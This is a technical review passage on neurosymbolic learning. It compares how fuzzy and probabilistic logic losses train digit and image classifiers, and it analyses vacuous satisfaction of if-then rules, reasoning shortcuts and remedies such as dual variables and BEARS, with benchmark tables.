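Takemura and Inoue (2026) provide the cleanest comparison in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*. They trained networks on MNIST addition with 10,000 training examples and five passes through the data. Averaged over ten runs, digit accuracy was 82.9% with Gödel operators, 87.5% with Łukasiewicz and 91.7% with product. This fits the analysis of the gradients, since Gödel trains only one output at a time. Computing the product through logarithms, which is mathematically the same function, gave 90.5%. Differences of about a point may be due to chance or numerical details, but the three logics differ by more than four points.

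The ranking depends on where the operators appear in the rule. Van Krieken and colleagues labelled 1% of the MNIST training images and used rules to learn from the rest, such as "if two images are both 3s, they show the same digit". Without rules, accuracy was 95.2%. When a single logic supplied every operator, with "if-then" in the "not P, or Q" form, product logic reached 96.5%, Gödel 95.3% and Łukasiewicz 94.9%. The product penalty had a weight of 10 and the other two a weight of 1, which may explain some of the difference.

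In another experiment with rules about pairs of digits that add up to 9, they varied only "and" and "or" and kept the other operators fixed. Łukasiewicz now reached 97.0%, while product fell to 20.3% and Gödel to 20.4%, far worse than using no rules. They suggest that flat regions do less harm here because each "and" joins only a few statements, whereas "for all" joins a whole batch. Their best results came from mixing operators from different logics, so many of the usual logical laws no longer hold.

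They also varied "if-then" on its own. The product version, 1 − p + pq, reached 96.3%, Łukasiewicz 96.0% and the Gödel R-implication 90.5%. The Łukasiewicz and Gödel versions have the same gradient for the consequent, but Gödel never lowers the antecedent. Lowering it is often correct, because most objects that are not black are not ravens. With the product version, only 9% of the total gradient went to consequents, and the pressure to lower antecedents can also teach a network to treat true ones as false.

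Medina Grespan and colleagues found that the form of "if-then" can matter more than the t-norm. They trained one network on labelled digits and two others to predict the last digit of the sum or product of two images, using only rules that linked them to the digit network. With 1,000 labelled digits and 5,000 unlabelled pairs, average accuracy on sums and products was:

| Translation | Accuracy |
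|---|---|
| Product, R-implication | 88.0% |
| Gödel, "not P, or Q" | 87.3% |
| Product, "not P, or Q" | 76.9% |
| Łukasiewicz | 75.9% |

These figures overstate how well Gödel and Łukasiewicz performed. Gödel training was unstable unless the network had first trained with the product R-implication, and the researchers had to replace the Łukasiewicz "and" with a plain sum to get a usable gradient. Łukasiewicz had preserved logical truths best, so preserving them was a poor predictor of how well a network would train.

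For this task, a simpler method worked slightly better than any of the rule losses. The researchers trained the digit network first, used its answers to label the pairs, and trained the other two networks on those labels. With 25,000 labelled digits, this method reached 93.0% on sums and products, compared with 91.8% for the best rule loss.

The same paper compared the translations on text chunking, which divides sentences into phrases. The researchers translated the labels into logic as well as the rules, so the choice of translation affected scores even before they added the rules. With a tenth of the training data, F1 scores without rules ranged from 70.3 for Gödel to 79.5 for product. Adding the rules raised each score by less than 0.7 points, so most of the difference between translations in this experiment came from how well the models learned from ordinary labels.

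Penalty weights complicate all such comparisons. In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with rules such as "if an image looks like a car, truck should be at least as probable as dog". For each logic, they tried weights up to 10 and kept the weight that gave the best combination of accuracy and compliance.

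| Translation of "if-then" | Weight | Accuracy | Rule satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | – | 79.1% | 48.7% |
| DL2 | 0.4 | 78.6% | 52.2% |
| Product, "not P, or Q" | 0.8 | 79.1% | 80.5% |
| Łukasiewicz | 6.0 | 76.1% | 87.8% |

The product version greatly improved compliance without reducing accuracy, while Łukasiewicz improved compliance more but lowered accuracy by three points. But the researchers warn that a poorly chosen weight can make a supposedly bad operator outperform a good one, and they suspect that this explains DL2's weak result. On a traffic-sign task with a different rule, DL2 performed about as well as the fuzzy logics. In their later paper, *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) used a method that automatically adjusts the balance between the two losses.

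### New puzzles and unfamiliar handwriting

*The Role of Transformer Architecture in the Logic-as-Loss Framework* (Medina Grespan and Srikumar, 2025) tested more directly whether rules carry over to new inputs. It used the product R-implication throughout and varied the size and shape of the network instead. The networks learned to solve 4×4 sudokus and 5×5 futoshikis (number grids with "greater than" signs between some cells). In the hardest version, the networks trained with only the prefilled cells and a penalty for breaking the rules. The best networks completely solved up to 75% of unseen futoshikis but only 12% of unseen sudokus. Networks with larger internal representations did worse on new puzzles because they overfitted the training puzzles.

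In another task, networks had to judge whether points lie on a straight line. They had labels for sets of three points and had to learn about larger sets from definitions such as "four points are in line if every three of them are". The smallest networks satisfied these rules perfectly but classified the labelled triples less accurately than before the rules were added. The researchers suspect that these networks found a trivial solution. For instance, answering "no" to every question satisfies all the definitions.

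The unseen puzzles came from the same collection as the training puzzles, so they did not test distribution shift. The comparisons by Takemura and Inoue, van Krieken and colleagues, Medina Grespan and colleagues, and Flinkow and colleagues in 2023 also don't show which operator works best under shift, because they all use the same kinds of images or text for training and testing.

The closest evidence comes from tests of whole methods. Takemura and Inoue repeated the experiment in which a network must learn to recognize 6s from a rule about upside-down 9s, and tested the networks on both MNIST and the unfamiliar USPS digits. Logic Tensor Networks classified 60.5% of MNIST images and 46.2% of USPS images correctly, compared with 88.4% and 70.3% for a network trained without the rule. Logic Tensor Networks recognized only 7.8% of the 6s in MNIST and 3.1% of those in USPS. Because they had barely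 learned to recognize 6s even in MNIST, the USPS result is weak evidence of how well a successfully learned rule would transfer.

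## Satisfying an if-then rule by making its condition false

In Takemura and Inoue's experiment, Logic Tensor Networks learned to recognize few 6s but still satisfied the rule. For 99.6% of the 6s in MNIST, the trained network did not classify the turned copy as a 9, so the rule's condition was false and the rule was satisfied vacuously. The gradient of the penalty helps explain why training so often produces this result.

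### Why the antecedent gives way first

The semantic loss of "if P then Q" is −log(1 − p(1 − q)). Write S for 1 − p(1 − q), the probability that the rule holds. A network does not set p and q directly. For each one it computes an unrestricted number, the logit, and converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. A small change in the logit of P changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so a probability close to 0 or 1 barely moves. The slopes of the loss with respect to the two logits have these sizes:

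push down on P = p(1 − p)(1 − q) / S

push up on Q = pq(1 − q) / S

The logit of P falls (1 − p)/q times as fast as the logit of Q rises, so it falls faster whenever p + q is below 1.

Suppose that p = 0.6 and q = 0.1. The push on P is 0.47, four times the push of 0.12 on Q. One training step of size 1 lowers p to 0.48 but raises q only to 0.11, and the ratio between the pushes grows to about 4.6. If training continued in very small steps and nothing else affected the two outputs, q would have reached only about 0.22 by the time p fell to 0.01. The rule would then hold with a probability above 0.99, although q would still be low.

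The starting point can also favour Q. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the factor is 0.2, so P still falls, but Q rises five times as fast. In an example from van Krieken and colleagues, a network assigns 0.6 to "raven" and 0.5 to "black". Under the product version of "if-then", training could raise "black" to 1 and lower "raven" to 0.3.

Other translations have similar gradients. The product penalty, p(1 − q), has the same ratio as semantic loss. For the Łukasiewicz penalty, the ratio is p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)) wherever the gradient is not zero, which is 2.7 in the example with p = 0.6 and q = 0.1.

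A class without labels starts at a particular disadvantage. Cross-entropy raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others, so each labelled image of another digit lowers the logit for "6", and no labelled image raises it. The network learns to give "6" a probability near zero on every image, including actual 6s. Labelled 9s look like turned 6s, so the network also learns to classify turned 6s as 9s, and p starts high. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.001, the push on P is 50 times the push on Q. The push on Q would be larger only if the network were more certain that the turned image is a 9 than that the upright image is not a 6.

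The calculation treats the two logits as independent, but a real network computes both with the same parameters. Training on labelled 9s probably makes it somewhat harder to lower P on turned 6s, because the two look alike. Experiments would be needed to tell whether this effect is strong enough to prevent it.

### The missing 6s

Li, Liu and colleagues found that it was not enough for any of the earlier methods. They trained LeNet-5, a small image network, for 60 passes through the data and averaged the results over five runs. The last three columns of the table cover only actual 6s in the MNIST test set.

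| Method | Accuracy on all digits | Rule satisfied | Antecedent false | Recognized as 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89.4% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 0.0% |
| DeepProbLog | 88.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| DL2 | 89.3% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| Semantic loss | 85.5% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Dual variables (their remedy) | 98.8% | 98.9% | 49.7% | 97.7% |

Semantic loss raised satisfaction of the rule by almost 70 points, but the network did not learn to recognize any 6s. For every method except the remedy, the rule held only where its condition was false. Overall accuracy also hides much of the failure, because only about a tenth of the test images are 6s and a network that misses all of them can still score about 90%.

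The penalties failed to help, and semantic loss also removed nearly all the cases from which the network could have learned. The network could learn from the rule only when it classified a turned 6 as a 9. It did this for 72.6% of the turned 6s when trained without a rule, but for only 3.0% when trained with semantic loss.

### Tracking which part of the rule is satisfied

The remedy starts from the equivalent rule "not P, or Q". Each part has a cost that measures how far the network's output is from making it true. A dual variable, τ, divides the weight between the two parts:

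cost of the rule = the minimum over τ of τ × cost(not P) + (1 − τ) × cost(Q)

τ lies between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5, and training adjusts it along with the network's parameters. For rules joined by "and", the method takes a maximum instead, which shifts weight towards the part with the highest penalty.

DL2 multiplies the costs of "not P" and Q, so the gradient for Q shrinks as P becomes false and disappears when the cost of "not P" reaches zero. In the weighted sum, the gradient for Q depends on τ rather than on the cost of "not P", so training can keep raising Q after P has started to fall.

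However, the formula does not favour Q. Li, Liu and colleagues prove that once the dual variables converge, the rule's penalty equals the smaller of the penalties for "not P" and Q, so all the weight goes to whichever is easier to satisfy. If "not P" becomes easier first, τ should move towards the vacuous solution. In their experiment the weights moved towards Q for the 6s, but this argument suggests that the result could depend on the starting point and on how fast τ changes relative to the network.

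The method also replaces the fixed penalty weight with 1/(2δ²), where δ² is the average cost in the current batch or 0.01, whichever is larger. The weight on the squared cost therefore grows as violations shrink, up to a limit of 50.

The researchers tested the method on three other tasks. The first was to read handwritten formulas in which two operators, such as "+" and "×", may not be adjacent. The second was to predict shortest distances in a network of 15 points, where the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A and no detour may be shorter than the direct prediction. The third was to classify CIFAR-100 images under a strict form of DL2's rule about groups of classes, with limits of 0 and 100%. The first figure in each cell is accuracy, or mean squared error for the distances, and the second is the share of cases that satisfy the rule.

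| Task | No rule | DL2 | Dual variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas, 2% labelled | 57.4%, 64.0% | 62.9%, 57.5% | 65.1%, 82.4% |
| Formulas, 5% labelled | 75.6%, 81.5% | 79.3%, 86.6% | 79.5%, 92.8% |
| Distances (lower error is better) | 8.90, 43.9% | 14.21, 65.3% | 7.09, 69.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 network | 46.6%, 48.5% | 45.3%, 78.4% | 56.0%, 87.2% |

The remedy also had the highest accuracy and rule satisfaction with the two other CIFAR-100 architectures. DL2 made the distance predictions more consistent but less accurate, so higher satisfaction did not indicate better learning there either. The researchers also trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on STL-10, a separate collection of photographs. The network trained with the remedy was more accurate than one trained without the rule, by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 points on STL-10, although both networks were only about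 half as accurate on STL-10. These results support the remedy as a way of training with rules, but only the digit experiment tests for vacuous satisfaction, because only it separates the parts of an if-then rule.

### A repeat with a different result

Takemura and Inoue repeated the digit experiment in 2026 with more methods, including a version of the dual-variable method based on its inventors' published code. DeepStochLog combines neural networks with probabilistic grammars. Takemura and Inoue's own method, MatLP, encodes the rules as matrices and checks them by matrix multiplication.

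| Method | Accuracy on all digits | Antecedent false on 6s | Recognized as 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 88.4% | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Semantic loss | 76.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepProbLog | 87.2% | 93.7% | 0.0% |
| Dual variables | 83.5% | 96.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0% | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| MatLP | 96.7% | 77.7% | 92.3% |

The two papers agree that semantic loss and DeepProbLog fail, but for the dual-variable method one reports an average of 97.7% over five runs and the other reports 0.0% over ten. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference, since none of the five runs can have scored below about 88% and essentially all of the ten failed.

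The experiments also differ in training length and in their mix of data, and both could matter. Takemura and Inoue trained for five passes through 10,000 examples, or about 1,560 parameter updates at their batch size of 32. Li, Liu and colleagues trained for 60 passes with batches of 128, which is about 28,000 updates if they used all 60,000 MNIST training images. If Q needs time to rise before τ settles, 1,560 updates may have been too few, although DeepStochLog and MatLP succeeded with that many. Takemura and Inoue also built each training example from one labelled image of another digit, one unlabelled 6 and its turned copy. The network therefore saw as many unlabelled 6s as labelled images, a much higher proportion of 6s than in MNIST, which changes the balance between the rule and the labels.

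Neither paper reports testing the dual-variable method in both set-ups while changing one feature at a time, so the reason for their conflicting results is unclear. The remedy may be sensitive to training length, the mix of examples or some detail of the implementation. The 97.7% result shows that the remedy can work, but it doesn't yet give developers reason to expect success on a new task.

The reason for the two successes in 2026 is also unclear. Takemura and Inoue attribute theirs to the direct correspondence between network outputs and logical statements. They say this forces near-binary values, so the network can satisfy the rule only by classifying the digit. But a confident "not a 9" is just as binary and also satisfies the rule. In their own results, NeurASP has the same kind of correspondence but recognized no 6s, and they conclude that the optimization method must matter too.

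MatLP's gradient does not explain its success either. If the auxiliary variable that marks a violation is zero, MatLP's loss for this rule is −log(1 − p + q) when p exceeds q. This is the negative logarithm of the Łukasiewicz truth value, whose gradient also favours lowering P when q is close to zero. DeepStochLog's encoding may have helped it. Its grammar includes a rule that rewrites a turned 9 as a 6, while the DeepProbLog program uses the plain disjunction "not a 9, or a 6", so the comparison involves different statements of the rule as well as different systems.

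Takemura and Inoue also reversed the task, removing the labels of the 9s and using the rule that if a turned image is a 6, the original is a 9. DeepStochLog recognized 96.2% of the 9s and MatLP 65.6%, while semantic loss, DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks, NeurASP and the dual-variable method recognized none. MatLP scored almost 27 points lower than on the original task, a large drop for such a small change.

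### Unfamiliar handwriting

Both papers then tested the networks on the USPS digits without further training. The last three columns refer to USPS.

| Network | 6s recognized, MNIST | 6s recognized | Antecedent false on 6s | Accuracy on all digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule (Li, Liu and colleagues) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.1% | 75.4% |
| Dual variables (Li, Liu and colleagues) | 97.7% | 75.2% | 90.5% | 80.2% |
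| No rule (Takemura and Inoue) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% | 70.3% |
| DeepStochLog (Takemura and Inoue) | 97.7% | 56.6% | 92.4% | 59.5% |
| MatLP (Takemura and Inoue) | 92.3% | 42.4% | 97.5% | 71.5% |

The first row shows that a lower violation rate under distribution shift doesn't necessarily mean a better network. In Li, Liu and colleagues' experiment, the network trained without the rule satisfied it on 27.4% of the 6s in MNIST and 81.1% of those in USPS. Satisfaction rose because the network was worse at classifying turned 6s as 9s in unfamiliar handwriting, although it had learned nothing more about the rule. The same thing happened in 2026, when satisfaction without the rule rose from 33.0% to 92.3%.

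The networks that had learned to recognize 6s lost much of that ability, but they also lost accuracy on the other digits. If about a tenth of the USPS images are 6s, DeepStochLog was right on roughly 60% of the other digits and 56.6% of the 6s, and the dual-variable network was right on roughly 81% and 75.2%. For these two networks, the class learned from the rule transferred only a little worse than the labelled classes. MatLP was right on roughly 75% of the other digits but only 42.4% of the 6s, so its ability to recognize 6s was more fragile.

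In the reversed task, recognition of 9s fell from 96.2% to 10.7% for DeepStochLog and from 65.6% to 19.4% for MatLP. In both tasks, DeepStochLog's overall accuracy on USPS was also lower than that of a network without the rule. The dual-variable method did much better under shift in its inventors' experiment, where its overall accuracy was close to the 82.1% of a network trained on every label. But the two papers' training procedures differ too much to conclude that the dual-variable method transfers better.

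None of these successful networks relied much on the rule to classify USPS digits. The dual-variable network classified only 9.5% of rotated 6s as 9s but recognized 75.2% of upright 6s. The rule had provided a training signal on MNIST, and a visual concept of a 6, not the rule, carried over to USPS.

### Reducing the bias

*Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He, Dai and Li, 2022) calls the pressure to make a rule's condition false "implication bias", and shows that the common "not P, or Q" translations all have it. Its explanation puts more emphasis on inputs the rule doesn't apply to. Most objects are not ravens, and each one that the network scores as slightly raven-like and not black adds a small push against "raven". Together these can outweigh the few relevant cases.

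They illustrate this with a toy dataset of four groups, in which every blue object is a circle and every circle is blue. They gave the network labels for shape and one rule linking colour and shape. The network initially predicted the colours correctly, but after training with the product penalty it avoided predicting blue. In one version it also got shapes wrong, despite the labels.

They reduce the influence of examples with a low penalty, since these are often the irrelevant ones. One version ignores examples whose penalty is below a threshold, another squares every penalty, and a third squares only small penalties. The main test arranged CIFAR-10 photographs into addition equations, with the ten classes standing for digits. A typical rule was that if the first two images are a 5 and a 2, the last two are a 0 and a 7. With one labelled photograph per class, accuracy was 19.0% with the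 ordinary fuzzy penalty, 67.9% with semantic loss, and 85.8% with two of the three new versions.

The comparison with semantic loss is less reliable than the one with the fuzzy penalty. To save computation, He and colleagues processed each rule separately and then combined the results, so they may not have computed the exact loss. The best weight for semantic loss was also the largest they tried, 0.5, so a larger one might have done better. On CIFAR-100, with rules such as "if the image is a shark, it is a fish", the new versions had almost no effect. With one label per class, the best reached 23.6% accuracy, compared with 23.0% without any rule. He and colleagues suggest that these rules were too weak, because knowing that an image shows a fish does not identify the species.

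Ignoring low penalties would not by itself solve the problem of the missing 6s. An actual 6 with p = 0.95 and q = 0.001 has a high penalty, so the method still trains on it, and the push on P is still 50 times the push on Q. Once p has fallen far enough, the penalty drops below the threshold and the method ignores the example, which removes the remaining pressure to raise Q. He and colleagues measured accuracy, not how often the antecedent was true, so their results do not show which mechanism produced the gain.

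A more direct approach is to use the Gödel R-implication, which never lowers P, but it did worse than using no rules in the digit experiment by van Krieken and colleagues. When they checked each update against the hidden labels, only 5% of the Gödel version's pressure to raise consequents was correct, compared with 73% for the product version. A network often assigns a little probability to a false antecedent, and if it cannot lower that probability, it has to raise a false consequent instead. With the product version, 98% of the pressure to lower antecedents was correct, but most of the antecedents in this experiment were false for about 99% of image pairs, so lowering them every time would have been right about as often.

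A compromise is to weaken the gradient where the network is already confident that the rule holds. In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) did this by passing the product version through an S-shaped curve, which raised accuracy slightly, from 96.9% to 97.3%. In the longer paper, the two versions tied at 96.3% with the Adam training algorithm, but the S-shaped version did better with plain gradient descent.

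He and colleagues also tried strengthening the rules from "if P then Q" to "P if and only if Q". This hurt accuracy when the set of rules was incomplete, because the stronger statements were then sometimes false. The change also would not remove the vacuous solution for the digits, since "P if and only if Q" holds when P and Q are both false.

### Telling real satisfaction from vacuous satisfaction

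Engineers who verify computer hardware face the same problem. *LASA* (2025), a paper on checking the security of chips, uses the example of a rule that every request eventually receives a grant. A system that never sends a request satisfies this rule vacuously. To detect this, engineers replace part of the rule with "true" and then with "false". If the verdict is the same both times, that part had no effect.

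The same check can be applied to the digit results. Replacing "the image is a 6" with "false" reduces the rule to "the turned image is not a 9". In Li, Liu and colleagues' experiment, the network trained with semantic loss satisfied both the original and the reduced rule on 97.0% of the 6s, so recognizing 6s contributed nothing to its satisfaction rate. The network trained with dual variables satisfied the original rule on 98.9% of the 6s but the reduced rule on only 49.7%, so about half of its satisfaction rate depended on recognizing 6s correctly.

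This check can also wrongly suggest that a network has not learned to recognize the consequent, because it tests only whether compliance depends on the consequent. In the reversed task of 2026, DeepStochLog made the antecedent false on 99.0% of the 9s but still recognized 96.2% of them. The reduced rule would have held almost as often as the original, although the network had learned the class.

*Modal Logic Neural Networks* (2025) uses a fuller set of measurements for a network that learns a relation between items. One of its rules is transitivity, which means that if A is related to B and B to C, then A is related to C. The paper reports the coverage, which is the share of cases where the antecedent is not zero, and the average satisfaction in those cases alone. If the coverage is zero, it leaves the average undefined instead of reporting perfect compliance. It also computes the same scores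 for 100 random relations of the same shape. The learned relations did not satisfy the two if-then rules meaningfully better than the random ones.

Li, Liu and colleagues' averages are enough to calculate the first two measurements for the digit experiment. The table again covers only actual 6s.

| Network and test set | Antecedent true | Rule broken in those cases | Recognized as 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
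| No rule, MNIST | 72.6% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Semantic loss, MNIST | 3.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| DL2, MNIST | 8.7% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Dual variables, MNIST | 50.3% | about 2% | 97.7% |
| Dual variables, USPS | 9.5% | about 13% | 75.2% |

Semantic loss reduced violations from 72.6% of the 6s to 3.0%, but the network still broke the rule every time the antecedent was true. This failure is visible in the conditional rate, which is the violation rate among cases where the antecedent is true. In Takemura and Inoue's repeat, that rate would have been undefined because semantic loss made the antecedent false on every 6.

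The recognition rate remains defined in both cases, but it needs a check against false positives, since a network that answered "6" to every image would score 100%. One of Takemura and Inoue's comparison networks, trained without logic, recognized 17.8% of the 6s in MNIST, compared with 0.0% for semantic loss, even though its accuracy over all ten digits was 11.9%, little better than guessing.

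## Satisfying the rules with the wrong concepts

A network can also satisfy a rule fully, without making its condition false, while using concepts that don't mean what its developers intended. This can happen when a network identifies the concepts in an input and logic derives the label from them. In MNIST addition, for example, the network identifies the digits in two images and the rule adds them, but the training data give only the sum. Developers expect the network to learn the digits this way, because misreading them should produce wrong sums.

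That expectation fails when wrong digits also give the right sums. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define such a reasoning shortcut through the training objective. Let L(p) be the average log-probability that the system gives to the correct labels when the network's concepts follow the distribution p. A shortcut meets two conditions:

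- L(p) is as high as any setting of the network's parameters can make it.
- p differs from the true distribution of concepts for at least some inputs.

The first condition separates shortcuts from ordinary errors. More training can help a network that has not yet learned the digits, because its loss can still fall. A shortcut is already an optimum, so leaving it would not lower the loss, even with more data of the same kind.

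The paper compares three systems that use the rule in different ways. DeepProbLog computes the probability of each sum by adding up the probabilities of the digit pairs that produce it. Logic Tensor Networks trains its digit classifier with a fuzzy penalty, then predicts the sum that best satisfies the rule. The third system trains its digit classifier with semantic loss, but a separate neural layer predicts the sum without using the rule.

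### Three readings of four equations

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, use a version of MNIST addition that is small enough to solve by hand. MNIST-Half contains only the digits 0 to 4, and every training pair comes from one of four equations:

0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 4 = 6

Suppose that one network reads both images and always gives the same name to the same digit. Let m(d) be the name it gives to digit d. The first equation requires m(0) + m(0) = 0, so m(0) = 0. The second then requires m(1) = 1. The other two give m(3) = 5 − m(2) and m(4) = 6 − m(2). No name can exceed 4, so m(2) must be 2, 3 or 4.

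| Digit in the image | Intended mapping | Shortcut A | Shortcut B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

All three mappings give the right sum for every training pair, so they all have the lowest possible loss.

Adding the equation 0 + 2 = 2 forces m(2) to be 2, which removes both shortcuts. Adding 0 + 3 = 3 or 0 + 4 = 4 would do the same. Adding 1 + 1 = 2 would remove neither, because both shortcuts already satisfy it. Requiring a different name for each digit would also remove both, since shortcut A uses 3 twice and shortcut B uses 1 twice.

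### Four conditions for shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues turn this kind of calculation into a general formula. They assume that each input has exactly one correct combination of concepts and that this combination determines the label. A mapping α takes each true combination g to the one that the network reports. The number of deterministic optima is then

the number of mappings α for which label(α(g)) = label(g) for every g in the training data

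The intended mapping always passes this test, and any others that pass are shortcuts. Four things affect the count:

- The rules. The more combinations of concepts lead to the same label, the more mappings pass.
- The training data. Every combination missing from the data is one less test for a mapping to pass.
- The loss. Training on labels alone imposes only the test above, while extra terms can add further tests.
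- The architecture. It determines which mappings the network can represent in the first place.

Even complete data can leave shortcuts. Suppose the label is the parity of three bits, meaning whether an odd number of them are 1. Each label applies to four of the eight combinations, so a network that reads all three bits together can map each combination to any of the four with the same parity. This gives 4⁸, or 65,536, optimal mappings. If a separate network reads each bit, only four remain, because the networks can read every bit correctly or flip any two of them. If the same network reads the bits one at a time, only the intended mapping remains.

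The researchers tested this by training until they had 30 nearly optimal networks for each system. When the networks could read all the concepts together, every network learned a shortcut on the parity task. On MNIST addition with all 100 digit pairs, 96.7% of networks learned one with DeepProbLog, 82.9% with semantic loss and 100% with Logic Tensor Networks. When the networks read each concept separately, which the paper calls disentanglement, none learned a shortcut on either task. Separate reading prevents a network from labelling a 1 and a 2 as 0 and 3, which have the same sum, because it must label each image without information about the other.

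Changing the logic does not remove deterministic shortcuts. In such a shortcut, the network assigns probability 1 to a combination of concepts that implies the correct label. The semantic loss is zero because all the probability is on satisfying assignments. The fuzzy penalty is also zero because every truth value is 0 or 1 and the rule is satisfied. The translations in the earlier sections can lead training to different optima, but these shortcuts are optima for all of them.

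### Unseen combinations and later tasks

Shortcuts become visible when the digits appear in new combinations. MNIST-Half leaves eleven sums out of training, counting a + b and b + a as the same sum. Both shortcuts get only one of the eleven right, 1 + 1 = 2. Shortcut A, for instance, reads 2 + 2 as 3 + 3 and answers 6.

Marconato and colleagues' experiments in the BEARS paper match this calculation. DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks all reached at least 90% accuracy on the sums they had trained on, but identified only about 43% of the digits correctly. On unseen sums, digit accuracy stayed at roughly 40%, while accuracy on the sums fell to barely above zero. Both tests used the same kind of handwriting, and only the pairing of the digits differed.

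MNIST-EvenOdd provides an even more extreme case. It uses all ten digits, but its training sums never mix even and odd digits:

- 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12
- 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10 and 3 + 9 = 12

Each line has six solutions in the digits 0 to 9, so there are 36 optimal mappings and 35 shortcuts. (The BEARS paper gives the number as 49, which appears to be a mistake.) One shortcut reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3, and reads 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 as 6, 8, 0, 2 and 4. It misreads every digit but still gets every training sum right. In the 2023 experiments, semantic loss had an F1 score of 99.3 out of 100 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits, which is what one would expect from the 25 shortcuts that misread every digit.

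The same problem arises in continual learning, where a system learns tasks one after another and reuses its concepts. A shortcut can fit the first task perfectly and fail on the next, as in the earlier example of the emergency vehicle that represents pedestrians as red lights. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, cite work from 2023 that found shortcuts persisting across tasks. The remedy in that earlier work combined some concept labels with rehearsal, which means revisiting earlier concepts while training on later tasks.

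### What the remedies achieved

The four conditions suggest corresponding remedies. Marconato and colleagues tried several on MNIST-EvenOdd, always with one network reading both images:

- Concept labels tell the network directly what some of the images show.
- A reconstruction penalty requires a second network to redraw the image from the predicted concept and some information about style. This discourages giving two digits the same name.
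- An entropy term encourages the network to use all ten names about equally often over the whole dataset.

The table gives the F1 score for digits, from 0 to 100.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and concept labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
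| Entropy and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Reconstruction does not rule out the shortcut that swaps even and odd digits. The shortcut gives each digit its own name, so it loses no information and the second network can redraw the images just as well. The entropy term does not rule it out either. Concept labels can distinguish the shortcut from the intended mapping, which helps explain why the combinations that include them worked best. Labels for every concept would in theory leave only the intended mapping, so the poor results for labels alone suggest that there were too few labels or that they had too little weight in the loss.

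Semantic loss gained less from the combinations than the other two systems did. The researchers attribute this to the separate layer that predicts the sum, which gives the system extra flexibility, so it can get the sums right even when it gets the digits wrong.

Adding a second task worked better than any of these remedies, although on a smaller problem. Networks trained on three pairs of digits had to predict the sum, the product or both. The F1 score for digits was 0.0 for all three systems with sums alone, 37.6 to 78.1 with products alone, and at least 98.3 with both. The second task helps because few wrong mappings preserve both sums and products. The difficulty is finding a second task that uses the same concepts and excludes the remaining shortcuts.

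Results on real images were more modest. In BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images, a system must decide whether a car can move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. The rules connect these actions to 21 concepts, such as a red light or a clear road. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. A network that learned the concepts from the labels alone scored 60.3 on the concepts, so about 60 may be close to the limit for this set-up. Some of the labels were poor, especially for left turns.

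### Making the network doubt its concepts

BEARS is instead designed to make the system uncertain about concepts that the rules leave ambiguous. It trains several networks, usually five, one after another. Each learns to predict the labels and is also rewarded for assigning different concepts from the networks before it. The system then averages their concept predictions. On MNIST-Half, one network might learn shortcut A and another shortcut B. Averaging their predictions would leave the system certain about 0 and 1 but uncertain about 2, 3 and 4.

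Marconato and colleagues measured the result with the expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Zero is ideal.

| System, on MNIST-Half | Digits, training sums | Digits, unseen sums | Sums, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| DeepProbLog with BEARS | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Semantic loss | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Semantic loss with BEARS | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
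| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Logic Tensor Networks with BEARS | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Before BEARS, all three systems were very confident about digits that they mostly misread. Their confidence about the training sums was accurate to within 0.02, so it did not reveal the problem. BEARS roughly halved the error for digits to 0.37, which is still large. An ordinary ensemble, which does not train its networks to disagree about the digits as BEARS does, reduced it only slightly. On BDD-OIA, BEARS with an ensemble of 20 lowered the concept error from 0.84 to 0.58.

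BEARS's uncertainty is an imprecise measure of ambiguity. The equations determine both 0 and 1, but BEARS was uncertain about every digit except 0, so its uncertainty about 1 was unnecessary. The paper's main text describes 0 as the only digit the equations determine, but its appendix notes that they also determine 1.

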